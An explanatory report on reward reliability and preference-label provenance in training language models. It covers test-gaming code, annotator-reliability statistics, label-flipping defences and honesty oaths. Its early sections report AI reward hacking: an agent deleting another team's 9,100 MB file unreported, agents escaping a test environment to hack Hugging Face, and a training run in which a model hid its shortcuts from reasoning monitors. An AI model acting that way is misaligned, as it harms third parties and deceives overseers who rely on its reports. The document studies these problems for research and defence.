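Even a reward that anyone can reproduce may go to the wrong program. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The correct rule is that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The developer writes four tests: 2000 and 2024 should give "yes", and 1900 and 2023 should give "no". The model submits this:

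```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The function contains only the two years for which the expected test answer is "yes", with no rule about leap years. It passes all four tests. A second program returns "yes" for every year divisible by 4. It is nearly always right, but it fails the test for 1900.

| Program | Tests passed | Reward | Correct for the years 1901 to 2100 |
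|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only for 2000 and 2024 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 153 of 200 |
| "Yes" for every year divisible by 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 199 of 200 |
| The full rule | 4 of 4 | 1 | 200 of 200 |

Anyone who re-runs the tests will get the same rewards, so no one can dispute the computation. But training on these rewards encourages the first program as much as the correct one, and discourages the second program. The developer wanted a function that works for any year, but the tests check only four years.

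More tests would help. If the developer instead picked ten years at random from 1901 to 2100 after the model submitted its code, the first program would pass all ten only about 7 per cent of the time. With 20 years, that falls to about 0.5 per cent. This works because the developer can work out the right answers from the known rule for leap years. It is much harder to write tests for whether code is secure or easy for other programmers to maintain.

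Re-running does expose another kind of cheating, in which a model changes the tests or the scoring software to record a pass. An auditor who runs the code against the original tests on a clean machine will see it fail. The leap-year function would still pass there, because that form of cheating leaves the tests and scoring software unchanged.

### How often current models cheat

*Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A grader that measured only free disk space would have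 recorded a success.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. These figures describe finished models in Gray Swan's scenarios, so they don't show what share of training rewards went to cheats. They do suggest that the problem persists in some current models and that developers can greatly reduce it.

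Rewarding a cheat during training may have wider effects. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian article about the same tests, cites Anthropic research from August 2026, which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. The article also describes a July incident in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. If the agents had found and submitted those answers, an automatic grader could have marked them correct, and re-running the grader would have given the same mark.

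### A penalty on the wrong text

A penalty for cheating is also a computed reward and can have the same fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that in one training run Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning.

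A model can lower such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to indicate cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

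The 61 per cent figure is based on word counts, so it doesn't mean that the model mentioned 61 per cent fewer shortcuts. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number rose by 26 per cent, as the warning signs did, it would have taken 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the wording of the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

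This was one small run that did not produce a released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and in that run the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, which might have become more common anyway as training went on. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

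Signing the reasoning wouldn't reveal shortcuts the model leaves out of it. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. The more control a model has, the less an auditor can infer from reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut.

The software could also have signed every penalty in Google's run, and an auditor who repeated the calculation with the same settings would have found nothing wrong. A signed list of the text each penalty covered would have been more useful, because a reviewer could have seen that it included the model's reasoning. But the reviewer would have had to know that the reasoning didn't belong there.

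## Estimating who is reliable from labels that carry names

A developer can't re-run an annotator's judgement like a program, but can compare it with other people's judgements of the same answers and with the annotator's other judgements. Both comparisons require knowing which labels came from the same person, which is probably the most useful information that provenance adds to preference data. Each annotator's identifier only has to stay the same from label to label, so "annotator 217" works as well as a name and passport number.

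### What random flips do

Suppose a share e of the labels come out the wrong way round, at random. If people prefer answer A with probability p, the share of recorded labels for A is

(1 − 2e)p + e

With p at 0.8 and e at 0.2, the developer sees 0.68. A developer who knows e can recover p by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6. But the correction magnifies chance variation, so matching the precision of clean labels takes nearly four times as many labels, or nearly 40 times as many if e is 0.4. If e is 0.5, the developer sees 0.5 whatever p is, so the labels can't be used to estimate p.

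Carelessness fits the same formula. An annotator who guesses on 40 per cent of pairs has an e of 0.2, because half the guesses are wrong by chance.

The developer usually doesn't know e, though, and may not be able to estimate it from a pool of anonymous labels. At least three situations produce 68 per cent for A, and they differ in how often the same person gives the same answer twice.

| What produces 68% for A | Same person's two labels match |
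|---|---|
| 68% of people prefer A, and every label is correct | 100% |
| 80% of people prefer A, and a fifth of labels flip at random | 68% |
| Each person picks A with a 68% chance every time | 56% |

In the first case, nearly a third of people really do prefer B, and correcting for noise would erase part of their view. In the second, the correction is right. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to find two labels by the same person on the same pair, which requires an identifier. (The 68 per cent in the second row is a coincidence.)

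### Error rates without an answer key

Repeated pairs measure consistency, but a person can be consistently wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The paper deals with patient records, where different doctors may record different answers from the same patient.

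Suppose three annotators label the same 1,000 pairs. All three agree on 440 pairs. Annotator 3 disagrees with the other two on 300, annotator 2 on 140 and annotator 1 on 120. A simple version of the method then works like this:

1. Guess the true labels by taking the majority choice on every pair.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from those guesses. Annotator 1 matches the majority on 88 per cent of pairs, annotator 2 on 86 and annotator 3 on 70.
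3. Use these accuracies to update the labels. When annotator 1 disagrees with the other two, there is now a 34 per cent chance that annotator 1 is right.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each uncertain label by its probability. They become 86, 84 and 63 per cent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

After several dozen rounds, the estimated accuracies settle at 90, 80 and 60 per cent, the values used to construct this example. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". At these accuracies, annotator 1 has a 60 per cent chance of being right when outvoted by the other two, so the method overrules the majority on those 120 pairs. This raises the share of correct labels from 87.6 per cent under majority voting to 90 per cent.

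Step 3 gives each annotator a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided that the annotators err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. One annotator of the first kind therefore outweighs five of the second, whose weights add up to 2.03. If the five all disagree with the one, there is only a 54 per cent chance that the one is right, and a sixth weak annotator siding with the five would reverse the result.

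The weight is zero for a person who always guesses and negative for one who is usually wrong. At 5 per cent accuracy it is −2.94, so a vote for A counts as strong evidence for B. The 404 Media contractor's sabotage would then be useful data. But the contractor also chose some labels at random. If half were random and the rest were 5 per cent accurate, overall accuracy would be 27.5 per cent and the weight only −0.97.

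Dawid and Skene's full method estimates each annotator's error rate separately for each true answer. This helps with habits such as favouring the answer on the left. Suppose someone picks the left answer 90 per cent of the time when it is better and 50 per cent of the time when it is worse. Choosing "left" is then weak evidence that the left answer is better, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, while choosing "right" favours the right answer with a ratio of 5. The calculation needs a record of which answer appeared on which side.

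Accounting for each annotator's separate error rates can overturn a majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2, but the probability of category 1 is only 11 per cent. It is this low because category 2 is four times as common, the first two annotators often mistake category 2 for category 1, and the third seldom mistakes category 1 for category 2.

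On tasks with known answers, the method usually beats majority voting. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives these error rates for three sets of labels from Mechanical Turk workers.

| Task | Items | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging search results (TREC) | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Identifying birds (Bluebird) | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
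| Judging whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

The bird result, which looks the most impressive, is an improvement of only ten errors, from 23 to 13. Other ways of estimating reliability did much worse than a plain vote on some tasks. One had an error rate of 49 per cent on the third task, about the same as flipping a coin.

### Where the estimates fail

A formula for agreement shows what the method can and cannot work out. If two annotators with accuracies p₁ and p₂ err independently, they agree on this share of pairs:

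½ + ½(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

In the example, annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of pairs, 1 and 3 on 58 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 56 per cent. These rates fit accuracies of 90, 80 and 60 per cent, but they fit accuracies of 10, 20 and 40 per cent equally well. Collecting more labels cannot show which set is right, because reversing every true label and every accuracy leaves all the agreement rates unchanged.

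Ruling out the reversed solution requires information from outside the labels. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts the calculation from the assumption that most annotators are consistent, which steers it away from that solution. A few gold questions would also work. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the method cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators are adversarial, although they saw no sign of adversarial labelling in their own data.

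Honest annotators can cause the same problem. If flattery misleads most annotators on some pairs, the method treats the flattering answers as correct and lowers the estimated accuracy of the annotators who rejected them.

With only two annotators, even the assumption that people are usually right isn't enough. Agreement on 74 per cent of pairs fits accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent, but it also fits 100 and 74. The simple version needs three people who have each labelled enough pairs in common with the others, and many preference datasets have just one label per pair. In that case the developer can compare annotators through the reward model, by adding a reliability β for each person to the Bradley-Terry formula:

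P(annotator picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s(A) − s(B))))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites several studies that give each annotator their own parameter, β. If response A scores one point more than response B, an annotator with a β of 2 picks A 88 per cent of the time, and one with a β of 0 picks A half the time. The standard formula gives everyone a β of 1. Because the scores come from the same labels, β measures how well a person agrees with what the reward model learned from everybody.

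Weights are also unreliable when an annotator has labelled few items. An annotator who is right on 80 of 100 items could easily have a true accuracy anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent, and the weight for 88 per cent is twice the weight for 72. An annotator who is right on all of only three items gets an infinite weight. To address this, *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) drops anyone who gave fewer than ten labels.

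Berend and Kontorovich analyse a gentler remedy, which uses the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight. An annotator who got three out of three right then gets a weight of 0.5. But the annotator with 90 per cent accuracy gets only 0.4, and the five with 60 per cent get 0.5 between them, so the five now outvote that annotator. Berend and Kontorovich prove that no rule based on estimated accuracies is best for every possible set of true ones. A developer who assumes in advance how accuracies vary can do better. If every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent is assumed equally likely, three out of three gives an estimate of 80 per cent and a log-odds weight of 1.39.

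The most damaging failure comes from shared errors. Suppose five annotators copy their choices from the same chatbot, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and a sixth works carefully and is right 90 per cent of the time. The five always agree, while the careful annotator agrees with them on 58 per cent of pairs. The method assumes independent errors, so its best fit rates the five as almost perfect and puts the careful annotator's accuracy at 58 per cent. A majority vote would also have followed the chatbot, but it would not have rated an honest annotator as unreliable.

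Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that group annotators with similar answers and treat each group more like a single source. These methods beat ordinary methods in a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups. Real data are harder, because accurate annotators also give similar answers. Other provenance data might help to distinguish agreement due to accuracy from agreement due to a common source, such as records showing that five accounts took the same training course or worked from the same device.

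Dawid and Skene's model assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same on every item, so a good annotator who happens to receive the closest and therefore hardest comparisons will seem unreliable. Some later models add a difficulty for each item, but this means estimating many more numbers. It is simpler to assign pairs at random, so that the hard ones are spread across annotators.

A single accuracy estimate per person also hides lies about one subject. Suppose a strategic annotator labels 1,000 pairs, falsifies all 20 that concern medicine doses and is right on 95 per cent of the rest. The annotator's overall accuracy is 93 per cent, so their labels still get a heavy weight, even on medicine doses. Estimating accuracy by subject would expose the 20 false labels if other people had judged the same pairs honestly.

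### When disagreement is not error

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item has a true answer, so when labels express preferences about style, it can count a minority taste as rater error.

Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer short answers and 30 per cent prefer detailed ones. In a fifth of pairs, the choice depends on length, and annotators pick their preferred style 90 per cent of the time. On all other pairs, everyone is right 90 per cent of the time. If the method treats the majority's taste as the truth, it estimates the minority's accuracy at only 74 per cent, and their weight falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Their preference for detail therefore more than halves their influence even on questions where length is irrelevant, such as medicine doses. If every pair depended on length, their estimated accuracy would be 10 per cent, and the method would count their votes for detail as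 votes for brevity.

One of the design choices Coyne lists for RLHF is whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. The simplest way to preserve it is to train on the share of votes instead of a single winning label. This needs no identifiers, but with them a developer can also estimate what each person values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points to hierarchical models, which treat annotators as different members of one population. A person's estimate starts near the population average and moves towards their own record as they give more labels. If the average annotator prefers detail half the time and that average counts for as much as ten labels, a person who chose detail in 9 of 10 comparisons gets an estimate of 70 per cent, and one who chose it in 90 of 100 gets 86 per cent.

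A developer could also sort people into groups with similar tastes and train a reward model for each. The finished model might then give brief answers to users who want them and longer ones to everyone else. If all users must get the same behaviour, somebody still has to decide how much each group counts.

A model of individual tastes can make the opposite mistake. If it is flexible enough, it will treat a habit of approving dangerous doses as a taste. It is right to assume a single true answer for questions of fact, but usually not for questions of style, so the developer has to choose a method for each subject. Repeated pairs help here too, because they separate unusual tastes from guesses.

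### A test on preference data

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (July 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to labels for training language models. They estimated each annotator's error rates for three possible labels (A, B or a tie), inferred the most probable true label for each comparison and removed the ties. In training, they gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. One of their datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators with stable identifiers.

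The average reliability was 0.646, nearly twice the 0.33 expected from choosing at random among three labels. A few people scored below 0.4, mostly because they had labelled too little for a stable estimate, so it would be unfair to pay or dismiss people based on such scores.

Huang and colleagues then trained two small open models with several methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO). On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, the reliability estimates raised the score in 10 of 12 comparisons. With DPO and MultiPref, they raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2 to 77.1. The largest gains came where ordinary training had sharply lowered the win rate. One method had cut Llama's from 36.9 to 6.1 per cent. With the estimates, the same method reached 26.1, still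 worse than no preference training.

It is less clear how much of this gain came from knowing which annotator gave each label. The method classed 29 per cent of MultiPref comparisons as ties, against 12 per cent under simple averaging, so it removed many more doubtful pairs. Simply dropping the pairs on which annotators had said they were least confident achieved about half of the gain, raising Llama's DPO score to 45.2.

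The second dataset, HelpSteer2, also complicates the case for identifiers, because it has none. Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the record as a stand-in, so "annotator 3" was whoever's annotation came third. Scores improved there too, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the positions capture real differences in how people annotate. That may be so, but much of the benefit could also come from better handling of ties and contested pairs, which is possible with anonymous labels. Scrambling the identifiers in MultiPref and repeating the training would show how much the identifiers contribute.

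### How noisy preference datasets are

Recent estimates of label noise range from about 1 to 60 per cent. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model trained on the other data confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Who judged | Share flagged |
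|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A label is flagged when the model fails to predict it, and nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong. The two highest figures are probably much too high. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, twice its number of training pairs, so they seem to have treated every answer as a separate item. Whether an answer won depends on the answer it was compared with, so a good answer that lost to a better one would look like an error. The low figures may be too low, because a model trained on labels that reward flattery will predict more flattery and flag none of them.

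Agreement between people gives another estimate of the error rate. The researchers in OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. If all their disagreement came from independent random errors, each of them was wrong on about 16 per cent of pairs. That falls within the 5 to 20 per cent that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for most real annotation. If some of the disagreement came from real differences of opinion, the error rate was lower.

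The highest figures come from robotics. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's choices with a programmed reward in two datasets about a simulated robot hand. The choices contradicted the reward 55 per cent of the time in one dataset and 60 per cent in the other. At 60 per cent, reversing every label would improve the data's agreement with the reward. Perhaps the annotators were judging something the reward doesn't measure, in which case the disagreement isn't noise.

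### Training on labels that may be wrong

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a robust version of DPO that replaces the usual penalty for a label with

((1 − e) × penalty for the label − e × penalty for the opposite label) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the model being trained scores A higher than B by 1. The ordinary penalties are again 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B. With e at 0.2, the corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. If A is better and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, the same as the ordinary penalty with clean labels.

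Assuming the wrong flip rate introduces its own error. If the true rate is 5 per cent and the developer assumes 20, a real preference of 80 per cent is estimated as 95. Identifiers help because the developer can use a different flip rate e for each annotator, instead of treating a careful person's labels as if a fifth of them were wrong. The correction still assumes that flips are equally likely on all pairs, but people make more mistakes on difficult ones.

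Filtering is meant to avoid that assumption. Pan and colleagues compare each label with the labels of similar answers and leave out the share that fits worst. In tests where they flipped labels on purpose, filtering increased how much of the variation in true scores a reward model could predict, from 9 to 31 per cent on HelpSteer and from 64 to 77 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method reached 28 and 75 per cent, so older techniques could already achieve most of the gain. When they used the reward models to train a language model, its score on one safety test rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

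The filter works best when the share of labels it discards is close to the share that are wrong, so the developer again needs to estimate that second share. It also relies on correct labels being more consistent than false ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could imitate a consistent pattern. The filter may also discard labels that reflect a minority taste, since they look out of place among their neighbours.

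Random flips are easier to handle than those of an attacker, who would choose the pairs that do the most harm. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tests its correction on random flips, swapping each pair with the same probability, up to 30 per cent. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a defence of DPO against an attacker who chooses which pairs to flip. In their simplified models, flipping a label changes each training step by a fixed amount that depends only on how much the two answers differ. A developer can therefore calculate before training which flips would do the most damage, without knowing whether anyone has made them. The defence removes the K most sensitive pairs, or gives them less weight, where K is the largest number of flips the developer wants to guard against.

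They tested it on 160,000 pairs from SHP with 30 per cent of the labels flipped, and measured the distance between the resulting model and one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the most sensitive pairs, removing them cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less against an attacker steering the model towards a chosen goal. Combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

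Yang and colleagues present 30 per cent as a severe stress test, not as an estimate of real attacks. When attackers flipped a smaller share, the defence sometimes did more damage than the attack, because it discards honest labels along with false ones. The guarantee applies only to the simplified models, and it fails if K is too small.

Identifiers can help a developer choose a reasonable K. If nobody may contribute more than 1,000 of 100,000 labels and the developer wants to withstand five corrupt annotators, K is 5,000, or 5 per cent of the labels. With anonymous labels, one person could have supplied any number of them. However, a defence against 5 per cent corruption may not be worth its cost, and the money could be better spent on checking the annotators.

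### Removing a discredited annotator

If a developer learns that annotator 217 has been falsifying labels for months, and the records carry identifiers, the developer can remove 217's labels with one query. Without identifiers, the developer would have to discard the whole dataset, as David Victorson had to do with his survey. Signatures stop anyone without the keys from moving the false labels to somebody else's identifier.

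The developer should then estimate everyone else's reliability again, since people who often agreed with 217 may have gained weight by doing so. Sometimes that isn't possible. If annotator 1 drops out of the three-person example, the only agreement rate left is the remaining pair's 56 per cent, and one rate isn't enough to work out either person's accuracy.

Deleting the labels doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Each label shifted the reward model's scores slightly, by an amount that depended on the shifts before it. The reward model stores only the final result, so it has no separate part that came from annotator 217. The main model then learned from those scores. If annotators then compared the main model's answers, the false labels also influenced which answers they saw.

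The reliable remedy is to train again without 217's labels. The developer can usually start from a copy of the main model saved before preference training, retrain the reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning. DPO has no reward model to retrain. If no earlier copy exists, or other models have since learned from this model's answers, the remedy takes much more work.

A developer can prepare for this by dividing the annotators into ten groups, training a reward model on each group's labels and averaging the ten scores. If annotator 217 is later discredited, the developer has to retrain only one of the ten reward models. However, each reward model is trained on less data, and the developer still has to repeat the main model's reinforcement learning.

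Retraining may be too expensive for a few hundred labels. A cheaper option is to estimate how the model would have differed without them and adjust it accordingly, but checking the estimate would require retraining. Another option is to collect honest labels on the subjects where 217 gave false ones and continue training. This can correct the answers that testers know to look for, but it may leave a backdoor in place because 217 may be the only person who knows the trigger.

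## Pledges, named responsibility and payments for honest reports

Preventing false labels is easier than removing their effects from a trained model. A digital signature can help prevent them only if it changes what people do before they submit a label. Software computes the signature in a fraction of a second, and an annotator may never notice it. An annotator has to read and agree to a signed promise to be honest, though, and may then feel bound by it. A platform could include the promise in the feedback record, but signing the record would not show that the annotator kept the promise.

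### The rise and fall of signing first

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published what looked like strong evidence that people report more honestly if they sign a promise first. In their first experiment, 101 people had five minutes to solve up to 20 maths puzzles for $1 each. They threw away their worksheets and reported their own scores on a mock tax form, not knowing that the researchers could check their real scores. Some signed a statement of accuracy at the top of the form, some at the bottom, and some not at all. The paper reported that 79 per cent of those who signed at the bottom exaggerated their scores, against 37 per cent of those who signed at the top. A second experiment with 60 people gave a similar result. In the third, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed first reported driving about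 10 per cent more miles, which suggested they were more honest, because low mileage usually means cheaper insurance.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people, none of which found that signing first reduced cheating. The team included all five original authors. Three of the studies used Mechanical Turk workers. The sixth study repeated the puzzle experiment with a larger sample of 1,235 people, enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect a seventh as large as the original.

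Kristal and colleagues also noticed that, before the experiment began, the insurance customers who signed at the bottom had odometer readings about 15,000 miles higher than those who signed at the top. They posted the data, and in 2021 the research blog Data Colada and a group of anonymous researchers showed that somebody had fabricated them. The miles driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000, and none were higher. People often round large numbers when they write them down, but the new readings contained no more round numbers than chance would produce. Nobody can tell from the data who fabricated them. The journal retracted the original paper the same year (Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*).

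Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, found a few rows out of order in the puzzle experiment's spreadsheet, and these rows showed an enormous effect. Excel's hidden record of its calculation order indicated that somebody had moved several of these rows by hand from one group to another. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after allegations of data fabrication in at least four studies, which Gino denies. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of Gino's claims against the university (Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one of them (Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

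A signed hash of the original puzzle data would have exposed the moved rows, but signing the mileage file would not have exposed mileages invented beforehand. Researchers caught those by examining the numbers.

The failed replications tested where on a form people sign. Only one of the six studies included a group that signed nothing, and Kristal and colleagues warn against using their work to judge whether a promise is better than no promise, which other experiments have tested.

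### What a promise can do

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath. The 21,506 participants, recruited through Prolific from the UK and US, earned money on an online sorting task, declared their earnings and paid 35 per cent tax on the declared amount, with no penalty for lying. Without an oath, people evaded 21 per cent of the tax. Ten of the oaths increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best of them almost halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect.

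How well an oath worked depended largely on its wording. Young (2025) reports in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that the most effective oath named the exact report people were about to make, their "final income from the sorting task". Oaths about character, such as "I am an honest person", had no effect. The researchers think a specific promise makes it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves. Two of the oaths worked better when people typed them out instead of ticking a box, and oaths worked slightly better when people took them just before the report. Neither experts nor lay people could predict which oaths would work best, so a platform would have to test its own.

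These results suggest that a general promise to act with integrity would be a poor choice for annotators. A better pledge might be "I will read both answers and pick the one I judge safer", typed at the start of each batch. But the participants took one oath in one sitting, and an annotator who types the same sentence every morning for six months may stop noticing it.

Other studies found smaller or less certain effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* combined seven studies. The average effect it found would cut the share of people who cheat from, for example, 20 per cent to about 17. In one of the seven, the oath increased cheating. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, researchers offered people a truth-telling oath to sign before they sent messages to a partner in a game. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 per cent, though the statistical evidence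 for the drop was weak. The oath mainly reduced selfish lies, which benefit the sender at the receiver's expense. An annotator who takes the pay for a comparison without reading it tells this kind of lie.

No published experiment appears to have tested a pledge on people who compare AI answers. The closest is *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (Jacquemet, James and colleagues, 2021), which covers 1,366 Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers asked them to flip a coin ten times and paid them 10 cents for each head they reported. Half the workers first had to say whether they would swear on their honour to answer truthfully, and all but two said yes. Ten heads in a row happens about once in a thousand attempts, but 12.9 per cent of the workers asked to swear reported it, compared with 17.8 per cent of the others.

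The researchers counted workers who finished within 30 seconds as never having flipped the coin, since that is too fast for ten flips. Their share was about 42 per cent without the oath and 40 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. This is discouraging for preference labels, because a worker who reports flips that never happened is much like an annotator who clicks without reading. If an oath reduced careless labels by the same proportion, a batch with 20 per cent careless labels would still have 19 per cent.

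An oath taken after the report may be more useful as evidence. Jacquemet and colleagues asked workers who had taken no oath beforehand to swear that their report was true, and told them that their answer would not affect their pay. Those who had reported many heads or finished too quickly were less likely to swear. A voluntary signature can therefore be some evidence of honesty, as in the earlier example where careful annotators signed more often than careless ones. It probably isn't if people lose work by refusing to sign.

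### A name on every label

Annotators who know that a developer can trace each label to them have reason to be more careful but also less candid. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues studied both effects in three studies with college students, reported in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (2012). Complete anonymity sometimes made the students readier to admit to things that others disapprove of, but it consistently made their reports less accurate and their answers less thoughtful.

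Asking people to identify themselves can also affect who takes part. In a randomised trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) asked some peer reviewers to let authors see their names. This had no important effect on the quality of the reviews or on the recommendations, but 35 per cent of these reviewers declined to review, against 23 per cent of those who could stay anonymous.

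Employees who rate their managers are in a position closer to an annotator's than peer reviewers are, because peer reviewers usually don't depend on the author for their income. David Antonioni found in 1994 that employees rated their managers more favourably when the ratings carried the employees' names. An annotator may worry that the client will drop people who disagree with its reviewers, or that a leak will show an employer or a government how they judged answers about religion or a war. A signature adds to the worry because it makes the label hard to disown, and an append-only log keeps the label permanently.

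Annotators who hide their preferences because their names are on the record err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators think a blunt answer about a religious practice is better than an evasive one, but a third of them pick the evasive answer because their labels are signed. The developer then sees an 80 to 20 split in favour of the evasive answer instead of 70 to 30. The reward model learns a score gap of 1.39 instead of 0.85, and the model trained on it ends up more evasive than the annotators wanted.

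Pseudonymous identifiers avoid part of this trade-off. An organisation separate from the developer checks annotators' identities and keeps the list that links "annotator 217" to a person. The developer sees only the number, which is enough to audit 217's work, pay by results and remove 217's labels. The organisation would reveal the name only under rules set in advance, for example after evidence of fraud. This might satisfy OWASP's demand for a specific, verified human, depending on who must be able to trace a label to a person.

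A pseudonym may preserve accountability. The harm in the anonymity studies came from *complete* anonymity, and a pseudonymous annotator still has a track record to protect. Researchers knew the Mechanical Turk workers who took the oath only by a user ID, and the oath still reduced their biggest lies. But a pseudonym hides little on a panel of five doctors, and thousands of choices about politics could identify someone even in a large group. A pseudonym also helps candour only if annotators believe it protects them, which will be hard to believe on a platform that photographs their screens.

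For the most sensitive subjects, software could also give annotators deniability, using a version of a survey method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. The annotator's device flips each label with a known probability, perhaps 20 per cent, before sending it. Nobody can then tell from one record what the annotator chose, but the developer can correct for the flips across the whole batch. At a 20 per cent flip rate, the developer needs nearly four times as many labels, and has much weaker evidence about each annotator.

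### Paying people to agree

Pledges rely on conscience, and named responsibility relies on fear of consequences. Payments can reward honesty more directly, but the contracts based on audits need an expert, an answer key or repeated items. *Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, avoids these requirements by paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's.

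The simplest scheme for rewarding honest reports pays two annotators whenever they agree on which of two answers is better. Suppose answers A and B are each better half the time, and each annotator independently judges correctly 80 per cent of the time. If both report honestly, they are both right on 64 per cent of pairs and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent. If both always say "A", they agree on every pair and earn the maximum without reading anything.

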